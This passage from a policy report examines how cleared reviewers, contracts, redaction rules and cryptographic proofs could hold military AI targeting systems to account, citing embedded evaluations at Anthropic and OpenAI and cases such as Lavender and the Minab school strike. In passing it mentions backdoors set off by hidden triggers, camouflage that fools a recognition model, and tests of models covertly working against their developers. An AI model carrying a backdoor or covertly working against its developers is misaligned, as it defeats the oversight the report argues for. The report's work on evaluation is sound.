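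The department's January strategy also sets a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy makes this "a primary procurement criterion", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define a material change either, but it ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The updated directive would be a natural place for a definition.

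The reviewer can set her own triggers in the meantime:

- If anyone changes the weights, the alert score or the sensor, the ministry reruns the tests on images that the supplier has not seen.
- If commanders want the model for a new kind of target, region or task, or give operators less time to check its suggestions, the committee reviews it again.
- If nobody has changed the model but operators start rejecting many more or many fewer of its alarms, the ministry investigates why.

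The rerun should compare the old and new versions image by image. Suppose each misses 80 of 1,000 launchers, but the new version finds 50 that the old one missed and misses 50 that the old one found. The miss rate is still 8 per cent, but operators who had learned where the old version fails would now be looking in the wrong places.

Once the images and software are ready, a rerun like this might take hours, so it need not delay a 30-day deployment. A full review takes much longer. Until it is finished, the ministry could keep using the old version, or use the new one with an extra human check.

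### The supplier's trade secrets

A security clearance does not entitle a reviewer to see a company's secrets. The supplier may own the weights, the training data and the test methods, and its contract with the ministry largely determines who may see them. An official could therefore be barred from showing the model to a reviewer who holds every clearance.

For its April study, GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had found it hard to establish rights over data and intellectual property. The 13 purchases cannot represent the whole government. One of them was Maven, whose officials were unsure which rights they needed and held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff. They still wanted more training afterwards.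 Early Maven contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold suppliers to account, and later ones have had more specific terms.

Most of the agreements that GAO examined in depth were for services, in which the supplier provides the AI's outputs and keeps the system working. This suits a model that needs constant maintenance, but the ministry may have no copy of the model to give a reviewer. She could submit images and record the answers, but could not verify which version of the model had produced them. Using an existing contract to save time can also limit what the buyer can require of the supplier. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to buy an AI planning tool in time for a deadline, and found that it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

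The Defense Department also uses "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it gave four AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each. GAO has found that such agreements can attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, but at the risk of less accountability and transparency.

Suppliers have a fair case for some secrecy, because a reviewer who studied a model's design could later take what she learned to a competitor. The committee's two-year ban on joining suppliers would reduce this risk, as would keeping the model in the ministry's own facility. The reviewer needs the weights mainly to find camouflage that fools the model and to look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. She needs test results and logs for almost everything else, and the supplier has a much weaker case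 for withholding those.

### Writing access into the contract

The best time to secure access is before the ministry chooses a supplier, while several companies are still competing for the contract. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House budget office, is a useful model. It sets rules for AI contracts at civilian agencies and does not apply to AI in national security systems, but a defence ministry could adapt it in the ways suggested in the last column of the table.

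| Subject | Rule for civilian agencies | Addition for a classified review |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Agencies must use data they have defined, which the supplier should not be able to access | The reviewer may bring her own data |
| Access | Suppliers must give agencies the access and time to evaluate the system, unless the agency lets them do the testing | The contract counts cleared outside reviewers as evaluators and provides a working copy |
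| Supplier's own tests | If the supplier does the testing, results must be detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, where practicable | Results for every image, including those from abandoned tests |
| Sharing | The contract must not stop an agency from disclosing test methods and results internally | The same freedom to share with oversight committees and cleared reviewers |
| New versions | Agencies are encouraged to require that new versions meet performance standards, or that suppliers restore the old one | The ministry keeps old versions and their logs for later review |
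| New features | Agencies should consider requiring notice | Notice of every change to weights, settings or filters |

A ministry could not simply copy the civilian terms, because the rule on sharing protects disclosure only within an agency. A supplier might still object when the agency wants to show the results to an outside committee. The White House memorandum leaves a similar gap. It orders standard testing methods and plans for a test range, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. This should give the government's own testers more resources, but it does not give reviewers from outside the department any right to use them.

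The contract should also settle who pays for the reviewer's copy of the software, since a company that charges for every copy may want to charge for that one too. GAO reports that proposals for targeting software on a new Army combat vehicle included licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which the Army rejected.

Governments have more bargaining power to get reviewers access to AI systems than they tend to use. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) links the June memorandum to the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on how its model could be used. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law permits. A department that is prepared to lose a supplier over how it may use a model could also insist on access for reviewers.

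If the ministry has already signed a contract without these terms, the reviewer can still sample whatever logs the government holds, interview the operators and, if the licence allows it, submit her own images through an operator's ordinary screen. For each test she could not run, she should record who refused it, whether they cited national security or the supplier's rights, and which of her findings are uncertain as a result.

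## Turning classified findings into something the public can read and check

The reviewer's list of refused tests goes into a classified report that perhaps a few dozen people will read. Everyone else gets the public version, an unclassified report or summary that officials have approved for release. Officials are right to cut sentences that would help an enemy, but they also have an incentive to cut ones that would embarrass them.

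### From classified report to public version

Reviewers usually produce a more readable public version if they write it alongside the classified report. American rules require authors to mark each paragraph of a classified document with its classification level. A reviewer can therefore state in one paragraph that a model misses far more launchers in some conditions than in others, and put the specific conditions, such as nets and fog, and the percentages in the next. If she mixes the finding and these details in one sentence, a security officer will probably delete the whole sentence.

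METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used a different order for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It first wrote a private report for each company that took part. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report after that. METR therefore knew what it could use when it began the public report, but the companies had made their choice before anyone had written the argument that needed the facts.

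The draft next goes to security review. In the US Defense Department, the prepublication review office sends it to each part of the government that owns some of the information. A report on one targeting system might need approval from the Air Force, the NSA and the agency that supplied the satellite images, and it can't be published until the last of them approves. Rewording settles many objections. For example, the report might name a province instead of a village, or give a season instead of a date.

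Disputes about the rest can last for months. In April 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to release the 500-page summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA, whose conduct the report condemned, led the security review. Officials returned the summary in August with about 15 per cent of the text blacked out. The committee argued for four more months and published it in December with about 7 per cent blacked out.

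A report can also be delayed after the secret material has been removed. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russia to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, in October 2019, after the agencies had cleared the text. He approved it only after the December election. By then only a new committee could publish the report, and Parliament did not form one until July 2020.

A law on military AI could set a timetable:

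- On day 1 the committee delivers the classified report and a draft public version together.
- By day 30 the ministry objects in writing, passage by passage, and describes the damage each one would do.
- By day 45 the committee accepts, rewords or disputes each cut.
- By day 60 the minister rules on the disputed passages and signs each refusal.
- By day 75 the committee publishes, with the gaps visible.

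The law also has to specify what happens if the ministry doesn't reply to a request to clear a draft. A reviewer who published an uncleared draft could go to prison, and a rule that treats silence as consent might release a secret because an official was away. A safer default would be to publish a single page that the ministry and the reviewers had cleared before the review started. It would name the reviewers and the kind of system, and note that the ministry had missed its deadline.

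Each redaction should have its own review date. Two years might be enough for a model's weak spots, since the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. An informant's name may need protection for decades. The ministry should have to request any extension and give reasons.

### Who has the last word

In late 2026, two AI companies and their outside evaluators agreed to terms similar to those of a classified review. The companies' secrets are mostly commercial and no evaluator needs a clearance, but the two sides still had to decide who could remove what from the published findings.

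Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto the conclusions of the METR staff it now hosts. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that this evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

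METR still disagreed with the company under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The reasoning in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is close to the case for cleared reviewers. The company cannot publish everything, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions. After redactions to METR's report, the public got the conclusions but little of the evidence. A House of Commons committee asked for the full text. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*,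 refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private.

Byrne's argument applies even more strongly to a defence ministry, which can send the uncut report to a legislative committee that already handles secrets. That committee can tell the public whether the cuts changed the report's meaning, even if it cannot reveal what was cut.

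OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether models covertly work against their developers. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the deal.

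Another nonprofit, Transluce, starts a six-week pilot in December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes about redactions.

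| Review | Who can remove text | What readers learn about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| British Intelligence and Security Committee | The Prime Minister, after consulting the committee | Whether there were any |
| Canadian committee of parliamentarians | The Prime Minister | Their extent and the reasons |
| US Senate Intelligence Committee | The executive in practice, although the full Senate can vote to publish over the president's objection | Where the gaps are |
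| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if the information is non-public | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information | How they affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo's ban on cutting unfavourable findings is weaker than it sounds, for the same reason as the American ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment. Both forbid acting on a particular motive, and anyone who wants a passage removed can usually give a different reason. The reviewer's right to tell readers that an important piece of evidence is missing is easier to enforce, because she can exercise it herself.

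Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If the company declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can still approach the evaluators, but the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An attestation rule protects a company from gossip, but in a military review it could also let a ministry block an operator's account of a mistake that nobody had logged. The reviewer should at least be free to publish how many statements the ministry declined to confirm.

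Rewording, like redaction, can change a report's meaning. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of an Anthropic risk report from August. The public version described the speed-up in the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader would have pictured a number some way below two.

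One remedy is to have someone compare the classified and public versions of a report before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was based on an unredacted copy of an earlier Anthropic report and covered the redactions planned for the public version. For a classified review, a cleared person who did not write the report could do this by checking whether an uncleared reader would reach the same conclusions as a cleared one.

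A minister who answers to voters should probably keep the final say on whether individual secrets are published, because a committee that misjudges the risk to an informant cannot undo the harm. The minister doesn't need any say over how the committee words its conclusion, or whether it reports that this power was used.

### A minimum public version

Whatever officials remove, a public version should contain:

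- the kind of system, its purpose and the version under review
- the reviewers' names and fields, and who appointed them
- what they saw and tested, and for how long
- what they asked for and did not get, who refused it, and on what grounds
- the conclusion, with the conditions in which it holds
- the votes and any dissents
- the advice, and whether the ministry followed it
- how much text officials removed, and when they will reconsider it

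Hardly anything on the list would help an enemy defeat the system. The names are the most likely exception, because foreign intelligence services might approach the reviewers. A ministry could withhold the names of junior staff for this reason, but committee members' names should be public, as are the names of advisers to the American surveillance court. It may not be clear for a year whether the ministry followed the advice, so the committee should publish a short follow-up.

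The specimen below concerns Lantern, an invented system.

> Lantern marks possible missile launchers in drone video, and an analyst confirms or rejects each mark. The Military AI Review Committee examined version 4.2 from February to May 2027. The legislature appointed its nine members, whose names and fields appear in the annex. Staff tested a working copy on 2,000 images that the supplier had never seen. They also drew 300 confirmed identifications from the complete log and interviewed 14 analysts without their superiors present. The ministry withheld the records of one operation on security grounds, and the supplier withheld its training data as a trade secret. We therefore cannot say how Lantern performed in that operation, or whether anyone collected the training data unlawfully. Lantern missed 8 per cent of launchers in our tests. It missed far more in one set of conditions, which our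 classified report describes. Later evidence identified 240 of the 300 objects, and nine of those were not launchers. We could not check the other 60. We find, by seven votes to two, that Lantern is fit for use outside those conditions. The two dissenting members would suspend it until the supplier provides the training data. We made four recommendations, and the minister accepted three. He rejected a minimum of one minute for each confirmation, because launchers can move in less time. He also removed two passages from this version, about 90 words in total. We agreed to one removal and dispute the other. He must reconsider both by June 2029.

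Without the sentence about one set of conditions, the 8 per cent would mislead most readers. An official might object that the sentence would encourage an enemy to look for those conditions, but any competent enemy presumably assumes that a recognition model has weak spots.

Now compare a statement of the more familiar kind:

> An independent panel of cleared experts has rigorously reviewed Lantern and is confident that the system meets the ministry's high standards for safe, lawful and responsible use.

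All of this could be true of the review in the specimen, but the ministry's statement would be just as accurate if the panel had watched a two-hour presentation by the supplier, examined an older version of the system and split five to four. A reader cannot tell whether the panel asked for anything it did not get. The statement also contains no fact that a later disclosure could contradict, so nobody could ever show that the ministry was wrong.

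### Lists of AI systems

A public version covers one system, but people also need to know roughly how many others nobody has reviewed. Most American civilian agencies have to publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI. The rules exempt the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and "national security systems" elsewhere in the government. Defense Department officials doubt that even their own count of the department's AI uses is complete.

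The exemption covers more than weapons. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, written while the Biden administration was drafting its rules for national security agencies, warned that the exemption's definition could extend from military targeting to domestic surveillance and immigration. It proposed that each agency list every exempt system, record why it is exempt, and have the Defense Department or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence check that decision. Each entry would cover the system's intended purpose, actual uses, any modifications, how staff interact with it, a summary of its training data, and its risks to civil rights. For a targeting system, the entry should also cover risks to civilians where it operates.

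Intended purpose and actual use should have separate columns, because a difference between them is one of the first things a reviewer looks for. But paperwork alone won't guarantee candour. The FBI published a privacy assessment of a system that uses AI to process and score tips from the public, but according to Just Security, the assessment did not mention AI.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued its national security memorandum on AI and an accompanying framework, which banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" ones. The framework required agencies to inventory their high-impact uses each year, list the purpose, benefits and risks of each, and send the inventory to the president's national security adviser, but it did not require them to publish the inventory.

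In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review what the government had done under it. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but Trump's own memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, now covers many of the same subjects. A duty in the 2024 documents may therefore no longer bind an agency if current policy doesn't repeat it. This may make little practical difference to citizens, because even the 2024 inventories went only to the White House.

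A ministry could keep the full inventory classified, give it to the committee, and publish each year how many systems support targeting, how many of those someone outside the programme has reviewed, and how many the ministry withdrew. Marijan doubts that outsiders will be able to audit military AI as thoroughly as armed forces audit it themselves. She also points out that some states have disclosed how many nuclear delivery systems they have and roughly how many warheads. Governments that can disclose this should also be able to publish an approximate number of targeting systems.

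Governments could also publish military lawyers' opinions on new AI weapons under a rule like the one for the American surveillance court. The attorney general and the intelligence director must review that court's significant opinions and declassify them to the "greatest extent practicable". According to Just Security, the released opinions typically describe the surveillance, any breaches of the rules and the legal reasoning. The government sometimes blacks out operational details, but it has released them in many cases. Military lawyers' opinions contain much the same mixture, but ministries would resist releasing them, arguing that legal advice is confidential.

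### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Readers of all these documents have to trust their authors. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. The simplest tool is the hash, the short code that a reviewer uses to confirm which model file she has. The committee can publish a hash of its classified report on the day it signs the report. Nobody can recover the text from a well-made hash. If the ministry releases the report in 2037, anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one, and the two will differ if even a comma has changed.

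Short or predictable records need extra protection. If the sealed record is only a miss rate between 0.0 and 100.0 per cent, an enemy can compute the fingerprints of all 1,001 possible values and see which one matches. The committee prevents this by adding a long random number to the record before sealing it, and must keep that number safe until the record is opened.

A tree of fingerprints lets officials reveal one part of a log and keep the rest secret. They fingerprint each record together with its own random number, combine the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and repeat until one fingerprint remains, then publish it. To prove that a record was in a log of 50,000, they need to release only that record, its random number and 16 other fingerprints. The same method works for the paragraphs of a report, so readers could check the visible parts of a partly redacted release against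 the published fingerprint.

A tree also makes sampling harder to rig. Suppose the ministry publishes the top fingerprint of its log on Monday, and Tuesday's national lottery numbers determine which 300 records the cleared reviewer must see. The ministry can no longer swap a bad record for a good one, and it could not have known on Monday which records to fix.

Fingerprints cost almost nothing, but they show only whether a record has changed since it was fingerprinted, not whether it was accurate. If an operator never logged a strike, the incomplete record will still match its fingerprint. A dishonest ministry could also fingerprint ten versions of a report and later release the most flattering one, so the rules should allow only one fingerprint per review and require it to be published in an official gazette.

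A zero-knowledge proof goes further. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. For the launcher model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The ministry publishes fingerprints of the model's weights and of 1,000 labelled test images.
2. It writes out the whole test as arithmetic: every multiplication inside the model for every image, then a count of the launchers missed.
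3. Software turns these steps into equations built so that one false step anywhere makes them fail at nearly every point where someone might check them.
4. The ministry proves that the equations hold at randomly chosen points, with random numbers masking the secret values.
5. Anyone can then confirm that the sealed model missed no more than 80 of the sealed launchers, without seeing a single image or weight.

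Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. In 2021 a system called zkCNN took 88 seconds to prove how an image classifier with 15 million parameters had labelled one picture, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that speed, 1,000 pictures would take about a day, which is practical for a test done once per version. Newer systems are faster, but a language model with many billions of parameters would take much more computation. Engineers often have to round the model's numbers to fit the method, so they must also show that the rounded model behaves like the one in use. Few voters or legislators could check the software themselves, so most people would still rely on experts, but they could choose any experts they liked, with or without a clearance.

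Arms control inspectors face the same problem with physical objects. An inspector needs to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead without learning its design. British and Norwegian researchers built a measuring device with an "information barrier" that shows only a green or red light. The inspector may still suspect that the host has rigged the device, and the host may worry that it records data.

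In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, then at Microsoft Research, proposed a way to verify a warhead without measuring its secret design. The inspector first picks a warhead she has reason to trust, such as one from a deployed missile. The host secretly preloads sets of neutron detectors with the opposite of that warhead's pattern. If a detector behind the trusted warhead would count 700 neutrons, the host preloads 300, for a total of 1,000. An identical object also gives about 1,000 in every detector, so the inspector sees a flat result and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through only 500 neutrons gives 800 and stands out. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which object, so a host who preloaded them dishonestly would risk discovery. Researchers have tested the method on blocks of metal, but no treaty has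 used it to verify warheads.

The precedent is encouraging because rivals who trust each other far less than a ministry and its voters do have taken the idea seriously. But the detectors show only that two objects match, so if the trusted warhead was a dummy, other dummies will match it too. AI verification has the same limit. A fingerprint can show that the model in a drone is the one that passed a test, and a zero-knowledge proof can show what score it got, but neither shows whether the test was the right one.

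A valid proof could confirm the 8 per cent miss rate in the hypothetical launcher test, but the figure would badly mislead anyone facing an enemy who hid all his launchers under nets. The proof also wouldn't check the labels, so if an analyst had labelled a lorry as a launcher, the model would be marked correct for making the same mistake. A cleared reviewer has to compare the sealed images with conditions in the war and sign a statement that they are similar.

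## What outsiders can find out without a clearance

Most people who investigate military AI work from contracts, court filings, leaks, satellite pictures and survivors' testimony, because they will never see a sealed test image or a classified log. They have learned a good deal this way about money, rules and deaths, but much less about what the software did.

### Budgets, contracts and information requests

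Money is usually the easiest thing to trace. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) found from budget and procurement records that the US Defense Department planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times the system's original 2024 budget. Such records can also reveal failures, such as the contract worth up to $22 billion that the Army awarded Microsoft in 2018 for augmented reality headsets with AI. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

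The department's total spending on AI is much harder to work out. The $13.4 billion it requested for autonomous systems in 2026 covers far more than the AI inside them, but leaves out AI for maintenance and some surveillance. Its intelligence branches can also classify their spending. Even the number of projects is uncertain. Toh and Ayoub cite a count of more than 800 for 2023, while officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The two counts presumably measure different things, since the department is unlikely to have halved its use of AI, but outsiders cannot reconcile them because the inventories are secret. Outsiders also cannot tell from a contract's price how often the software is wrong.

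Anyone can request more records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold those that are properly classified or contain trade secrets. They may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if admitting it would reveal a secret. A requester can sue, and a judge can read the record in private, but judges usually accept officials' predictions of the harm that release would cause. In 2019 the Defense Department told The Intercept that it had found 5,000 pages about Google's work on Project Maven and that all were exempt from release.

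Azmat Khan of The New York Times did much better with a request about outcomes. In 2017 she began asking for the military's own assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State, and she sued to get them. By December 2021 she had more than 1,300, which she compared with what she found at the bombed sites. Some of the assessments described in detail how analysts had misread drone video. A similar assessment of an AI-assisted strike could be very revealing if the assessor had recorded what the software recommended. But Khan's work took more than four years, and the department would probably have replaced the model in that time.

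### What the Anthropic case put on the public record

A lawsuit can bring out documents that officials would never release on request. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" in place of those terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the quoted prohibitions and much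 of this timeline from a court opinion.

The Pentagon argued that neither it nor its contractors could rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time" over its "ideological" views, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) put it. A commander whose plans depend on a model has good reason to worry about this. Many voters would also rather have elected officials than a company decide which lawful uses to allow. Anthropic replied that it was willing to support national security work except for two uses, and that the government was punishing it for refusing to allow them. The government did not help its case by trying at the same time to adopt Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos, for use against cyber threats.

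The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary, announced afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation two to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

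Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Samuel Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

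The dispute made public the limits at issue, the government's stated reasons and a nearly day-by-day account of the negotiations, but not how the armed forces used Claude. The judges had to decide whether the department could exclude a supplier, which did not require them to find out whether the model was good at ranking targets.

Suppliers' statements do not fill this gap, partly because suppliers may not know how the military uses their models. Asked about a strike on an Iranian school, Amodei said he did "not know exactly" how the military had used Claude in it, according to Aliran. OpenAI has published parts of its agreement, while the wording of Google's became public through a news report. According to ClearanceJobs, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and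 control". "Should not" is weak language for a contract, and Google is unlikely to notice a breach if it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model.

### Lavender and the limits of inside sources

People who have used a system can describe habits that contracts don't mention. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", helped the army strike them at home at night, when they were with their families, according to Democracy Now!. One source said officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man. An excerpt published by Longreads (2024) describes a policy that let officers adopt Lavender's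 lists without checking the intelligence behind them.

Global Player reported that the sources also alleged that about 10 per cent of the people marked were marked in error. They said the army approved wide use of the lists after officers checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. If the officers checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 7 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

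The officers' definition of an error matters more. The sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, or people who shared a militant's name and nickname. If a checker accepted any link to Hamas as correct, the share of those marked who were lawful targets might be well below 90 per cent. The list also doesn't show how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian also published a report, but according to The Conversation it used the same sources, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Six officers can describe what they saw in their own units better than the army as a whole. Some may have wanted to shift blame to a machine or to their commanders, although they also took a considerable risk by talking.

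The Israeli military disputed parts of the reporting. It accepted that its intelligence officers used AI but said that the output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts a person approved each strike, but the accounts differ on whether that person checked anything. Approval logs and the intelligence files that officers opened could largely settle this. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who ran the West Point experiment, thought the reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong, but they did not have the logs either.

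Later reporting has supported parts of the story. The Guardian described a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how it used machine learning to find people who resembled known militants, and said that people made the decisions. The lecture makes it hard to maintain that the army had only a database, but it isn't evidence about the 20 seconds. In 2025 the Guardian and the two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its business records, found evidence for parts of the report and cut off some services. It said it had not looked at the customer's content, so even its own review could show little about how the recordings affected any strike.

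### The school in Minab

Outsiders can investigate a bombed building more directly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

Its researchers went through dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees to group siblings and link children to parents who also died. When an Iranian prosecutor published a list of victims in April, they initially counted only the 152 deaths they could match to independent sources, and raised the total later. The Iranian government's figure had meanwhile fallen from 168 to 156. This kind of careful counting is slow, but people can do it and check it without a clearance.

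Amnesty International UK investigated the site using satellite images, video and interviews with three people who had direct information. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

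The part AI played is much less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets in the campaign and choose the weapons. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the US command responsible for the region declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the school strike.

Anonymous sources have offered several explanations for the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Reed Albergotti reported that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Former officials who told him how the United States normally selects such targets thought the compound had probably been on a list compiled over decades. This is plausible, but they inferred it from usual practice. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles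 Times, reported that others had missed an analyst's note and that computer systems did not share information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the targeting platform had carried warnings to recheck old intelligence and that staff had ignored them for "expediency".

These accounts could all be true, and none excludes a role for AI. Albergotti concluded in March that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong", a stronger claim than his evidence supports. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. The newspaper wrote that Claude does not directly create targets, while The Decoder states that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving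 AI, sensibly lists Maven and Claude as only "alleged" to be implicated.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human would have made the final decision in almost any strike planned with Maven, so this does little to explain how the school became a target.

According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, the department's investigators gave their findings to the regional command in April, and an official blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Representative Jason Crow asked for them again on 13 October and requested a release date by the 26th. As of 23 October, the department had not published the findings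 or announced a release date.

### Why the cause is so hard to establish

Outsiders can investigate a missile strike by examining the crater and fragments and talking to witnesses, but the only evidence of what an AI system recommended is in the military's computers. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), an analyst said that an AI error was possible but hard to confirm, because outsiders don't know what intelligence goes into the system or how it generates targets.

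Several different failures could have sent the missiles to the school. The table lists five possibilities, none of them established, and the record that would help confirm or rule out each one.

| Possible failure | Part played by software | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took the site from an old list without using AI | None | The target entry's full edit history |
| Software ranked an outdated entry highly | It passed on a human error faster | The inputs, ranking and software version |
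| Software warned that the entry was old, and staff ignored it | It gave a correct warning | The alert log, showing who dismissed it and when |
| Image software failed to recognise a school | It made its own error | The image, label and score |
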